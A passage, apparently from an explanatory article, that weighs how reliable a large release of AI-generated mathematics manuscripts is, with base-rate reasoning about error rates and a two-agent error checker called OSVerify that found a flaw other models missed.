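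The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but that is not an estimate of the error rate, because mathematicians could have read only a small part of 722 papers in a few days, and a revision may fix something minor. The number of attempts is a further reason for caution. If the model failed on 3,400 of the 4,000 problems and its checks passed 5% of the failed proofs, 170 wrong manuscripts would have got through, nearly a quarter of the release, unless somebody caught them by trying to formalise them. The actual numbers are unknown, but a check that looks very accurate on a balanced test could still leave many errors in a collection of this size.

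Liu's research group has developed its own checker, OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real. A verifier and a meta-verifier divide the work in the same way, but OSVerify prompts existing models instead of training new ones. Running on GPT-6 Astra, it reported mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI manuscripts. In summarizing the results, Liu doesn't separate fatal errors from slips or explain how the group chose the 11, so the result can't be extended to the other 711.

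The group also tried OSVerify on a number theory paper about the Manin constant. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra had found no error in 12 rounds of review. OSVerify found one and suggested a fix, even though it used GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra. This suggests that having one agent search for faults and another confirm them can find errors that ordinary repeated review misses. However, this is a single case, reported by the people who built the system.
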